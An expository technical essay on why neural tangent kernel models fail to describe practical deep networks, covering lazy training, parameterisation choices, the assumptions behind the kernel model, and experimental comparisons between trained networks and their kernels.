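# Why kernel models fail to describe practical deep networks: batch normalisation, attention and cross-entropy

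## Kernel models of training and the assumptions they need

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple non-linear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. Training starts from random weights and uses gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on a set of training examples, and each step moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the outputs depend non-linearly on the parameters, no general formula gives the parameters that training ends with, or how well the trained network predicts on new inputs.

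A kernel method fixes a list of features of the input in advance and learns only the coefficients of their weighted sum. Its training depends on the features only through the kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by taking the inner product of their feature vectors. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that fully connected networks turn into kernel methods as their layers become infinitely wide. This gave theorists a solvable model of deep learning, and they have since published many papers trying to infer facts about real networks from the kernel.

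Most practical networks use ingredients that the first theorem does not cover. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network by their mean and variance over the current batch of examples. Attention, the central operation of the transformers behind language models, forms weighted averages over the positions of an input, using weights that the network computes from the input itself. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, penalises a low predicted probability for the correct class. Whether the kernel description still holds with any of these depends on its exact assumptions.

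### The network and its tangent kernel

Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network on input x, where θ is the vector of all its parameters. The output is a single number for now. There are N training examples x₁, …, x_N with targets y₁, …, y_N, and every hidden layer has m units, its width. In the fully connected network of Jacot and colleagues, each layer computes

h(next layer) = (1/√m) W σ(h) + β b,

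where h is the vector of values entering the activation σ, W is the weight matrix, b is a vector of biases and β is a constant. All weights and biases start as independent Gaussian draws with variance 1.

Let the loss be a sum over examples, and let gⱼ be its derivative with respect to the output on example j. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and it changes the parameters at the rate

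dθ/dt = −Σⱼ gⱼ ∇f(xⱼ; θ),

where ∇ is the gradient in the parameters. By the chain rule, the output on any input x, whether a training example or a new one, changes at the rate ∇f(x; θ) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −Σⱼ Kₜ(x, xⱼ) gⱼ, with Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θₜ) · ∇f(x′; θₜ).

The function Kₜ is the empirical neural tangent kernel (empirical NTK) at time t. The change in the outputs is minus the kernel times the gradient of the loss. This derivation is exact and holds for any differentiable loss and any width.

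On a training set of N examples, the kernel becomes an N by N matrix, the Gram matrix, with entries Kₜ(xᵢ, xⱼ). In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) writes this matrix as J Jᵀ, where J is the Jacobian, whose i-th row is the parameter gradient of the output on example i. An entry is large when two examples have similar parameter gradients. A step that corrects the output on one of them then also moves the output on the other in the same direction.

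For a network with several outputs, each entry of the kernel matrix is itself a small matrix with one row and one column per output. Jacot and colleagues show that in the infinite-width limit this small matrix is a multiple of the identity, so the network behaves like several single-output networks trained independently.

The output equation is exact but not yet useful, because Kₜ depends on θₜ and therefore on the whole course of training. The kernel approach consists in replacing Kₜ by its initial value K₀. This is the same as replacing the network by its linearisation, the first-order Taylor expansion

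f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The linearised network is still non-linear in x. It is linear only in θ, with the initial gradients as its fixed features.

### Squared loss and a fixed kernel

For the squared loss, half the sum of (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the derivative gᵢ is the error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. If r is the vector of the N errors and K is the fixed Gram matrix, the output equation on the training set is the linear differential equation dr/dt = −K r, which has the solution r(t) = exp(−Kt) r(0).

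Because K is symmetric, it has N perpendicular eigenvectors, and it multiplies each one by its eigenvalue λ. The initial error is a sum of components, or modes, along these eigenvectors. Each mode decays independently as exp(−λt).

An example with two training points shows this. Suppose the kernel value of each point with itself is 5.05 and the value between the two is 4.95, so the kernel barely distinguishes them. The eigenvector (1, 1), along which both outputs move together, has eigenvalue 10. The eigenvector (1, −1), along which they move apart, has eigenvalue 0.1. Let both outputs start at 0 and let the targets be 1 and 0. At time 0.5, the error along (1, 1) has shrunk to 0.7% of its initial size, but the error along (1, −1) is still at 95%, so the outputs are about 0.52 and 0.47. The network has learned the average of the two targets but almost nothing about the difference between them.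 The error along (1, 1) takes a time of 0.46 to fall to 1% of its initial size, and the error along (1, −1) takes 46. The loss drops quickly from 0.5 to about 0.23 and then seems to stall, although the dynamics have not changed.

The same algebra covers new inputs. Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, a survey of the field, integrate the output equation for an arbitrary x and obtain

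fₜ(x) = f₀(x) − K(x, X) K⁻¹ (I − exp(−Kt)) (f₀(X) − y),

where X stands for the training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them. In the example, a test input with kernel value 5 to both training examples gets the prediction 0.5 (1 − exp(−10t)). It settles at the average almost at once and the slow mode never affects it. As t grows, the formula turns into kernel regression without regularisation, plus a term that comes from the random initial outputs.

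Spectral analyses of neural networks use three consequences of this solution. The first is an order of learning. Training fits the components of the target with large eigenvalues first, and those with small eigenvalues late or, in a run of realistic length, never. For 512 MNIST images of handwritten digits and a network of width 10,000, Jacot and colleagues found that the three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. (Their loss is an average over the examples rather than a sum, which divides every eigenvalue by N.) The first mode is nearly the constant function. With these eigenvalues, the error in the first mode falls to 1% of its initial value at a time of about 100, and the error in the second at about 4,300. Jacot and colleagues also argue that this order favours early stopping, because the directions with small eigenvalues are typically noisier and a run that ends early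 leaves them unfitted.

Second, the kernel model gives a condition for convergence. The smallest eigenvalue sets the rate at which the last mode decays, and if it is positive, the training error goes to zero even though the loss is non-convex in θ. This conclusion does not require a fixed kernel. Zhao gives a short proof that if all eigenvalues of Kₜ stay above some λ > 0 while the kernel moves, the squared loss still falls at least as fast as exp(−2λt). But the eigenvectors at time t are then no longer those at time 0, so the initial kernel no longer predicts when each mode decays.

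The third and most ambitious use of kernel models is to explain generalisation. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) does this through polynomial regression. Suppose gradient descent fits a function on the interval from −1 to 1 using Legendre polynomials, a standard family of orthogonal polynomials, in their usual normalisation. The eigenvalue for degree k is proportional to 1/(2k + 1), so gradient descent learns the degree-10 component 21 times more slowly than the constant. When there are more coefficients than data points, it fits as much of the data as it can with low degrees and uses high degrees for the remainder. This helps generalisation if the true function is mostly low-degree and the noise is not.

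For a wide network in the kernel limit, the NTK spectrum plays the same role, and generalisation depends on how well the target aligns with the eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. In the two-example case, the parameters must move further when alignment is poor. The squared distance they move is the sum of each squared error component divided by its eigenvalue, which is 0.05 for the common mode and 5 for the difference. Lavie and colleagues add that in practice networks often operate far from this limit.

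### Why width freezes the kernel

All of this needs a reason why K₀ could stand in for Kₜ. Jacot and colleagues supplied it in two theorems. The first concerns the random initial network: as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, the empirical NTK converges to a deterministic function, the limiting NTK, which depends only on the depth, the activation and the variance of the initial parameters. They compute it layer by layer. The kernel of a network with one more layer is

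Θ(new) = Θ(old) × Σ′ + Σ(new),

where Σ is the covariance of the random signals at two inputs and Σ′ is the matching average for the derivative of the activation. The term Σ(new) comes from training the last layer and the other term from training everything below it.

Their second theorem states that the kernel stays at this limit throughout any fixed time interval, provided the size of the loss gradient, integrated over that interval, stays bounded as the width grows. Squared loss meets this condition because its error only shrinks during training.

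The mechanism is easiest to see with one hidden layer and a scalar input, a case that Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, work out. Let

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢ x),

with each vᵢ fixed at +1 or −1 and only the wᵢ trained. The derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢ σ′(wᵢ x) x/√m. The squared length of the whole gradient is a sum of m such terms squared, each of size about 1/m, so it is of order one at any width. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is diagonal here because each weight enters through its own unit, and its entries are vᵢ σ″(wᵢ x) x²/√m. The relevant size of a matrix is how much it can stretch a vector, which for a diagonal matrix is the largest entry and not the sum. That is of order 1/√m. Many small contributions add up in the gradient, and in the Hessian they do not.

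If the Hessian is small, the gradient is nearly constant, and so is the kernel. Liu and colleagues prove that if the Hessian stays below ε within a distance R of the initial parameters, the kernel changes by at most a constant times εR in that region. They extend the 1/√m scaling, up to logarithmic factors, to deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with smooth activations, where m is the width of the narrowest hidden layer. They also point out that the tangent kernel is constant only if the model is exactly linear in its parameters.

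In the one-layer example, each weight moves by about 1/√m during training, but there are m weights, so the total distance is of order one at any width. It can't be less, because the output has to change by an order-one amount and the gradient has order-one length. Wide networks are often said to be nearly linear because their weights hardly move, which is true only of each weight individually.

Liu and colleagues support this point with a counterexample in which the output f of a wide network passes through a non-linear function φ, while the weights and their movement stay the same. The kernel is then multiplied by φ′(f)² and changes by an order-one amount during training, at any width. With the sigmoid, which turns a real number into a probability, that factor falls more than 600-fold as the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.99. Kernel analyses of classifiers therefore take f to be the logits,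 the outputs before the sigmoid or softmax is applied. A single narrow layer in the middle of the network, even a linear one, generally destroys the near-linearity too.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended the result from a fixed time interval to the whole of training. For squared loss, a positive smallest eigenvalue and a small enough learning rate, they prove that the outputs of the network and its linearisation never differ by more than order 1/√m. Their experiments supported this under favourable conditions. A network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 images, followed the formula closely in its outputs and even in individual weights. However, the limit takes the width to infinity with the dataset held fixed, and they observed that the approximation error grows with the size of the dataset.

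### The lazy-training criterion

Width is one route to a frozen kernel. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, asked when any differentiable model, neural or not, trains like its linearisation. They call this lazy training, and their criterion comes from looking at a single small gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction and changes the Jacobian by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls substantially before the Jacobian has changed noticeably. Estimating both fractions for the squared loss gives the condition

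κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ × ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖² ≪ 1,

where Df is the Jacobian on the training data and D²f the second derivative. In words, the initial error times the curvature must be small next to the squared Jacobian. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, since a model can be lazy with a large κ.

There are two ways to make κ small. One is to multiply the output by a large constant α. If the initial output is zero, the error stays the same, the curvature grows by α and the squared Jacobian by α², so κ falls as 1/α. Any smooth model becomes lazy this way. The other is width. For a two-layer network with output scale α(m) and initial weights that average out to zero output, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times

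1/√m + 1/(m α(m)).

With the 1/√m scale used in the NTK literature, both terms vanish as m grows. With a 1/m scale, the second term stays at order one, so the bound no longer guarantees lazy training. The infinite-width limit is then the mean-field limit, in which the hidden units move.

Liu and colleagues object to treating rescaling and large width as one phenomenon. Rescaling reduces the first factor of κ, the initial error, because it is equivalent to moving the targets towards the initial output, which nobody does in ordinary training. In the wide networks of Jacot and colleagues, the initial error is of order one, and the ratio of curvature to squared Jacobian vanishes instead. The objection seems right about the mechanism, though both routes end in the same linear model and the criterion covers both.

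Lazy training also reduced accuracy in an experiment by Chizat and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a widened residual network reached 91.0% test accuracy when trained normally and 56.7% when forced into the lazy regime. The lazy network reached only 55.0% on its own training data, which they attributed to a badly conditioned linearised model, meaning one with a very wide spread of eigenvalues. Part of the gap is therefore due to slow optimisation rather than poor features.

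### Standard, NTK and maximal-update parameterisation

Whether a wide network is lazy therefore depends on scale factors. A parameterisation is a rule that sets these factors as functions of m. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) describe each rule by a multiplier and an initial variance for each layer's weights, and a single learning rate for the whole network.

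Standard parameterisation, the default in common software, has no multipliers and starts the weights in the hidden and output layers with variance 1/m. Golikov and colleagues show with a one-hidden-layer network that the initial NTK grows in proportion to the width m. A learning rate that does not shrink with width makes such a network unstable, and Yang and Hu find that the largest stable rate is of order 1/m. That rate cancels the growth of the NTK, and the infinite-width limit is again a kernel method.

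NTK parameterisation draws all weights with variance 1 and multiplies the hidden and output layers by 1/√m, where m is the width. The initial function has the same distribution as under the standard rule, but the gradients are smaller, so the kernel has a finite limit as m grows and a learning rate of order one works at every width. Hidden activations change by about 1/√m during training, so the change vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

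Yang and Hu proposed maximal-update parameterisation (muP), which makes the initial output weights smaller by a further factor of √m, where m is the width, and lets the earlier layers learn correspondingly faster. Every layer then changes as much as it can without blowing up, and hidden activations change by an order-one amount at any width. The initial output tends to zero as m grows.

Folding the multipliers into the weights makes the three comparable and turns the single learning rate into an effective rate for each layer. Each cell gives the values for the first, hidden and output layers, in that order, up to constants.

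| Parameterisation | Initial weight variance | Learning rate | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, at its largest stable rate | 1, 1/m, 1/m | 1/m, 1/m, 1/m | fixed kernel |
| NTK | 1, 1/m, 1/m | 1, 1/m, 1/m | fixed kernel |
| muP | 1, 1/m, 1/m² | m, 1, 1/m | feature learning |

Feature learning means that the hidden representations, and with them the empirical NTK, change by an amount that does not vanish with width. For fully connected networks, Yang and Hu prove that every workable rule in the family they study for scaling weights and learning rates with width gives either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, never both. Infinite width therefore does not by itself make training lazy or justify a kernel model.

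### Five assumptions

The mode-by-mode solution, and every conclusion that uses the spectrum of the initial kernel to describe a trained network, rests on the following.

1. The kernel at initialisation has a deterministic limit. Otherwise each random draw of the weights has its own kernel and its own spectrum, and there is no single object to analyse. In the one-hidden-layer case the empirical NTK is an average over m independent units, and the law of large numbers does the rest. Deeper networks need the same averaging at every layer. Golikov and colleagues describe a formalism, tensor programs, that extends the convergence proof well beyond fully connected networks. It still requires that the quantities in question be averages over a growing number of nearly independent units, under a suitable scaling.

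2. The kernel stays constant for all of training. This is a separate claim from the first, since a kernel can have a perfectly good limit at time zero and move away from it afterwards. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers a fixed time interval on which the loss gradients have a bounded integral. The version of Lee and colleagues covers all times, for squared loss only. Both hold the dataset fixed while the width grows.

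3. The network treats each input separately. Accounts of the NTK seldom state this, because the notation f(x; θ) already contains it: the output on x depends on x and the parameters and on nothing else. If it also depends on which other examples share a batch with x, then the gradient for x changes with its company, and K(x, x′) is no longer a function of two inputs. One can still form a matrix of gradients for a given batch. That matrix belongs to the batch as a whole, and the formula for predictions on a new input does not carry over from it.

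4. The loss is squared. Only then is the loss gradient equal to the error, which makes the output equation linear and lets the modes decouple. For cross-entropy the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target, and the probability is a non-linear function of all the logits of an example. Even with a perfectly fixed kernel, the eigenvectors of K then influence one another, and no mode decays as exp(−λt). The end point differs too. Under squared loss the outputs converge to the targets, whereas Lee and colleagues observed that with cross-entropy some logits keep growing.

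5. Learning rates are small enough for gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps of size η, and each step multiplies a mode by 1 − ηλ where gradient flow would multiply it by exp(−ηλ). The two agree only if ηλ is small for the largest eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, a step size of 0.1 removes the fast mode in one step and needs 459 steps to bring the slow one down to 1%. At 0.25 the fast mode is multiplied by −1.5 each time and training diverges. Lee and colleagues prove their theorem for rates below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), which is 0.198 here. Below that threshold the linear model with discrete steps is still exactly solvable, so the assumption costs little as long as it holds. But Yang and Hu point out that practitioners usually choose the step size as large as possible to speed up training, which puts real runs near or beyond the edge of what the theorem covers.

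## How far trained networks are from their kernels

Ordinary networks are narrower and train at higher learning rates than the theorems assume, so only experiments can show how well the kernel model approximates them. Most of these experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use small image classifiers. They compare a trained network with two kernel models, one using the network's empirical NTK at initialisation and the other the limiting NTK.

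### Ways to measure the departure

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, compare two Gram matrices K and K′ by their kernel distance,

S = 1 − Tr(K K′ᵀ) / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖).

The trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The distance is 0 if the two matrices differ only by a scale factor, and it is never more than 1. Kernel velocity is the kernel distance between two moments in training, divided by the time between them. Fort and colleagues use an interval of 0.4 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

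Kernel distance is unaffected by a change of overall scale, even though doubling the kernel doubles the speed of learning. It also depends mostly on the large eigenvalues. If the kernel on two examples has eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, and training raises the smaller one to 1, the model learns the difference between the examples ten times faster, but the kernel distance is only 0.004. Velocity has the same weaknesses, and it also depends on the interval over which it is measured. For small changes, kernel distance grows with the square of the angle between the matrices, so halving the interval halves the velocity of a steadily drifting kernel. Velocities from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

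Neither quantity involves the targets. *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training* (Shan and Bordelon, 2021) tracks one that does, the kernel alignment yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²), where y is the vector of targets. With targets 1 and −1 in the example above, alignment rises from 0.01 to 0.10. Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and its loss fell faster than that of the kernel model with the initial kernel. The kernel model was still slower when they scaled the initial kernel up to the size of the final one. The network's kernel had changed in structure as well as in size, and its alignment with the targets had risen substantially.

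The accuracy gap is simply the difference in test accuracy between a network and its kernel model. It is the easiest measure to interpret, but two models can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, add that the ranking of two models can flip with the size of the dataset or the choice of training settings. They prefer the data-scaling exponent β, which they obtain by fitting a power law to the test error as the number of training examples N grows:

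error ≈ c N^(−β).

A larger exponent means the model gains more from additional data. The exponent leaves out the constant c, so a model with the larger exponent can still have the higher error at every dataset size anyone has tried. Estimating the exponent takes many training runs and a large dataset.

### Accuracy of infinite-width kernels

*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the limiting NTK of convolutional networks. Earlier work had approximated this kernel with the gradients of randomly initialised finite networks, which lowers accuracy considerably. For an 11-layer convolutional network with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all image positions before the output layer, the exact kernel reached 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10. This was 10 points above the best earlier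 result for a fixed Gaussian-process kernel, but 5 to 6 points below the finite network of the same architecture, trained without batch normalisation or data augmentation.

A year later, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) ran a much broader comparison on the same dataset in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. Their fully connected base networks had 2,048 units per layer, and their convolutional ones had 512 channels per layer. They trained both with squared loss, a small constant learning rate and no regularisation. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the NTK parameterisation. Its last column adds weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and early stopping.

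| Architecture | Base network | Infinite-width NTK | Network with weight decay and early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 58.3 | 54.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 66.8 | 75.9 |
| Convolutional, global average pooling | 80.6 | 77.0 | 81.2 |

The kernel beats the base network on two of the three architectures. The comparison slightly favours the kernel, because Lee and colleagues tuned a regularisation strength for it and used none for the base network. Random variation between networks explains much of the kernel's advantage on the fully connected architecture, since averaging the predictions of 64 networks with different initial weights closes the gap. With pooling, the same averaging raises the networks' accuracy to about 85% and extends their lead over the kernel.

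The last column matters more for comparing networks with their kernels. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero, whereas the corresponding regularisation in kernel regression pulls them towards their initial values. Adding weight decay therefore moves a network out of the kernel regime. Together with early stopping, it raises the unpooled convolutional network's score by 15 points, well above that of its kernel.

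Two further results from these experiments make accuracy gaps hard to interpret. The kernel of a network in which only the last layer trains often did better than the NTK (78.0% against 77.0% for the pooled architecture), so the NTK does not seem to capture what a network gains from training its earlier layers. The linearised version of the pooled finite network reached only about 70% on test images. After more than ten million steps it had still fitted less than 90% of its training data, because pooling widens the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues by a factor of about 1,024, the number of pixels in the image. As with the lazy network of Chizat and colleagues, slow optimisation explains part of the low accuracy.

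Better kernels can also close the gap. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) describes a kernel with a local pooling operation. With horizontally flipped copies of the images, it reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching AlexNet, the convolutional network that made deep learning popular in 2012. But this kernel corresponds to training only the last layer, and its accuracy does not show whether AlexNet itself trains like a kernel model.

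### The kernel during training

Fort and colleagues measured the kernel during training, mainly in ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation and shortcut connections that carry each block's input past the block. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Kernel velocity started high, dropped within the first few epochs and then settled at a low value above zero. Practitioners usually lower the learning rate in steps, which would itself slow the kernel, so Fort and colleagues repeated the run at a constant rate and saw the same pattern.

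They also made two copies of the network at various epochs and trained each copy on different random batches. Two copies made at the start of training ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between their weights. For copies made after two to five epochs, the barrier had almost disappeared, and the kernel velocity fell along with it.

In their best-known experiment, they trained the full network up to some epoch, linearised it there, and trained only the linear model from then on. Linearising at initialisation gives the usual kernel model. Linearising after three or four epochs instead cut the linear model's error by at least a factor of three. When they linearised after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of a full 200-epoch run, the linear model roughly matched the fully trained network.

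The design favours the linear model in two ways. The model starts from the network's predictions at the chosen epoch, so part of its accuracy comes from ordinary training, and Fort and colleagues stopped training it at the point of lowest test error. They also found that the match in accuracy does not always extend to the weights. For a wider residual network, the linear model improved when they linearised later in training, but putting its trained weights back into the original network did not improve that network.

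To test the effect of the learning rate, they also compared the linear model with a non-linear network that continued training from the same epoch at a rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the original. This network did better than the linear model only when it started from one of the first few epochs. From later epochs, the linear model described slow training well, but not training at the normal rate, which kept an advantage for much longer.

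### Scaling with data

Vyas and colleagues chose conditions that favoured agreement between the network and its kernel. They used the NTK parameterisation, squared loss and the same optimiser settings for the network and both kernel models, so all three must agree at infinite width. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large set of generated images that resemble CIFAR-10. They used a small convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer.

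The exponents were 0.185 for the empirical NTK at initialisation, 0.213 for the infinite-width NTK and 0.307 for the network. If we ignore the error floor in their fit, halving the error takes about 42 times as much data with the empirical kernel, 26 times with the infinite-width one and 10 times with the network. On a second task, classifying digits in photographs of house numbers as odd or even, the exponents were 0.19, 0.22 and 0.28. They then varied the network's training on the first task.

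| Change from the base run | Network's exponent |
|---|---|
| None | 0.307 |
| Width 16 | 0.276 |
| Width 1,024 | 0.279 |
| Learning rate 3 times higher | 0.333 |
| Learning rate 10 times lower | 0.262 |
| Learning rate 1,000 times lower | 0.204 |
| All examples in every step | 0.294 |
| No momentum | 0.310 |
| No early stopping (width 512) | 0.292 |

Only the run with the lowest learning rate falls to the level of the infinite-width kernel.

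The network and its kernels agree at infinite width, so a network that outperforms the infinite kernel must get worse at some point as it widens. Vyas and colleagues observed this on the digit task with 1,000 training examples and widths up to 4,096. The kernel model's error fell steadily towards that of the infinite kernel, while the network's error fell below that value and then rose towards it. On the dog and horse task, with 4,000 examples and widths up to 1,024, the rise was weaker. These results contradict the common view that more width never hurts, at least under the NTK parameterisation.

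They also studied the after-kernel, the empirical NTK at the end of training. When they fitted a kernel model using a network's after-kernel to the same examples the network was trained on, its error was very close to the network's. Unlike Fort and colleagues, they used only the gradient features and left out the network's own predictions, so those predictions can't explain the match. The after-kernel therefore accounts for the network's improvement over its initial kernel.

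However, the after-kernel is not a fixed kernel that explains the network, because it depends on how much data the network has seen. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 500 and about a million examples, extracted the kernel from each, and fitted each kernel to only 500 examples. The error kept falling as the network's training set grew. When they instead took the kernel from a network trained on 16,000 or 64,000 examples and varied the number of examples it was fitted to, the exponents were only 0.103 and 0.097. The kernel from 64,000 examples was more accurate but had a slightly lower exponent, so the exponent alone is not a good measure of a kernel.

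Vyas and colleagues disagree with Fort and colleagues, who described a rapid early phase of kernel change followed by a slower, stable one. Vyas and colleagues extracted the kernel at many points during training on 64,000 examples, fitted each kernel to the full training set, and plotted its test error against time with both axes logarithmic. The error was flat for about 140 steps, or half an epoch, and then fell along a nearly straight line until the network had fitted more than 95% of its training data, after 32 epochs. A straight line on these axes means that the error falls by the same factor from epoch 1 to epoch 4 as from epoch 8 to epoch 32. On ordinary axes, the same curve looks like a sudden drop followed by a plateau.

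Vyas and colleagues regard the measurements in the two papers as compatible, and that seems right. Their plot removes much of the reason to believe that the kernel's quality changes sharply, but it does not address the disappearing barrier between copies, which is a qualitative change however one draws the time axis. Whether or not the change in kernel quality is sharp, the kernel at initialisation is a poor guide after the first epoch and continues to lose relevance.

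On the same task, Vyas and colleagues added the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion at initialisation to the fixed-features model, but the resulting model still did not reach the network's exponent.

### Failed predictions

*On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) tested the kernel model by examining methods that researchers had used it to justify, in optimisation, uncertainty estimation and learning a series of tasks. If ordinary networks are close to the kernel regime, the arguments for these methods should hold for them.

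In optimisation, the near-linearity of wide networks suggests that second-order methods, which use curvature to choose each step, should converge very fast. An earlier theorem guarantees this for one such method, natural gradient descent, under two conditions. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the initial Gram matrix must be positive, and the Jacobian J must satisfy

‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ (C/3) √λ_min, with C at most 1/2,

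for all parameters θ within a certain distance of the initial θ₀. Wenger and colleagues checked both conditions on networks ranging from a two-layer one with 16 artificial data points to a 10-layer wide residual network with 400 CIFAR-10 images. The eigenvalue condition held at modest widths, around 500 units for the fully connected networks. The Jacobian condition failed for every network at every width, including the two-layer network with ten million units. In theory the change in the Jacobian shrinks only as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving it takes 64 times as many units. More training data made the violation worse.

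These conditions are sufficient for fast convergence, but Wenger and colleagues did not show that they are necessary. Natural gradient descent could therefore still converge quickly on these networks, even though the experiment shows that the guarantee does not apply to them.

Their test of uncertainty used bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action, sees only that action's reward, and has to balance trying new actions against repeating good ones. The algorithm they studied adds γ times the estimated uncertainty to each predicted reward. Kernel theory gives a formula for γ with near-optimal guarantees, but with realistic networks its values grow so quickly that the algorithm explores almost all the time. On standard benchmark datasets, the algorithm with this formula outperformed only random choice, and widening the network from 100 to 1,024 units made no visible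 difference. A constant γ of 0.01 did best. That version also took its uncertainties from an empirical NTK at the trained weights, so the failure concerns the infinite-width formula rather than the use of tangent kernels in general.

The last prediction was that wide networks forget less when they learn tasks in sequence, because in the kernel regime their weights barely move. As the width of a two-layer network trained on rotated MNIST digits grew, forgetting decreased and the relative change in its weights approached zero. Forgetting also decreased with width in residual networks trained on image tasks for 5 epochs per task, but mainly because the wider ones had learned each task less well and had less to forget. After 50 epochs per task, forgetting no longer decreased with width, and the weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those in common use.

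It is hard to say how wide a network would have to be, because the available guarantees are pessimistic. For a network with L hidden layers and ReLU activations, which replace negative values by zero, Arora and colleagues prove that a width of order L⁶/ε⁴ is enough to bring each initial kernel value within (L + 1)ε of its limit. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, that is about seven million units per layer for three layers and ε = 0.1. The results on training usually also need a width far larger than the number of training examples, but Vyas and colleagues point out that in practice the width is nearly always far smaller.

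### Is "lazy" the right word?

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to the term "lazy" because it suggests that hidden layers stay still. In the kernel regime, as with the weights, each activation changes by only about 1/√m, but the layer as a whole moves a distance of order one, and this movement contributes to the change in the output. They conclude that the contrast between lazy training and feature learning is too simple.

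Their evidence comes from a two-layer ReLU network trained on part of text8, a collection of Wikipedia text. At a width of 10,000, the activations of the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.90, and no single unit changed by more than about 0.10 on average over the inputs. At a width of 30,000, these figures were 10.56 and 0.14. They interpret this as small individual changes with a large total. But if each unit's change shrank as 1/√m, where m is the width, tripling the width would leave the total constant and reduce the individual changes by a factor of 1.7. Instead, both rose, and the root-mean-square change per unit went from 0.049 to 0.061. The two runs therefore do not show individual changes vanishing while the total persists. They may have differed in how far training went, or the network may not yet have been in the kernel regime.

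St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product between the hidden activations of two inputs changes during training, even as the last hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. This inner product is a sum over the layer's m units and grows in proportion to m. Feature learning in Yang and Hu's sense requires a change that remains after dividing by m, and in the kernel regime the divided change goes to zero. "Lazy" is therefore misleading if it suggests that nothing inside the network changes. The result does not affect the theorem that the limiting kernel stays fixed, or the predictions that follow from that theorem.

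### Evidence on causes

The next table lists which of the three ingredients each main experiment used. "Unspecified" means the paper does not name the ingredient.

| Experiment | Batch normalisation | Attention | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | no | no | squared, for the kernel |
| Lee and colleagues (2020) | no | no | squared, with a side comparison to cross-entropy |
| Fort and colleagues, main runs | yes | no | unspecified |
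| Fort and colleagues, repeat runs | no | no | unspecified |
| Vyas and colleagues | no | no | squared |
| Wenger and colleagues, optimisation | no in the fully connected networks, unspecified in the residual one | no | squared |
| Wenger and colleagues, bandits | no | no | unspecified |
| Wenger and colleagues, sequences of tasks | no in the two-layer network, unspecified in the residual ones | no | unspecified |
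| St-Arnaud and colleagues | no | no | squared |

None of these networks uses attention, and kernel measurements on transformers come from separate work. The experiment by Vyas and colleagues is the most informative, because they found a clear gap between a plain convolutional network and its kernel using squared loss and no batch normalisation or attention. Batch normalisation, attention and cross-entropy therefore cannot be the only reasons why practical networks depart from their kernels.

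The remaining differences between the network and the kernel in that experiment are finite width and a finite learning rate, and the exponents suggest that the learning rate matters a great deal. Changing the width from 16 to 1,024 barely changed the exponent, while lowering the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 reduced it from 0.307 to 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel. Even the normal rate was low enough for the linear model to converge, so a rate at which the linear model converges can still take the network far from it. Vyas and colleagues tested the lowest rate at only one width and could not tell whether it was low enough to represent gradient flow. On an artificial task where they could use even lower rates, the network still outperformed both kernels in the gradient-flow limit, although it did better at higher rates. The learning rate probably accounts for much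 of the gap on images, but not for all of it in general.

This gap must also close as the width goes to infinity, since the NTK parameterisation guarantees a kernel limit. Batch normalisation, attention and cross-entropy raise a different problem. If the output on one image depends on the rest of its batch, or if the loss gradient is not linear in the outputs, an assumption of the kernel description fails, and extra width does not restore it. Finding a gap in networks without these ingredients is therefore no evidence that the ingredients are harmless.

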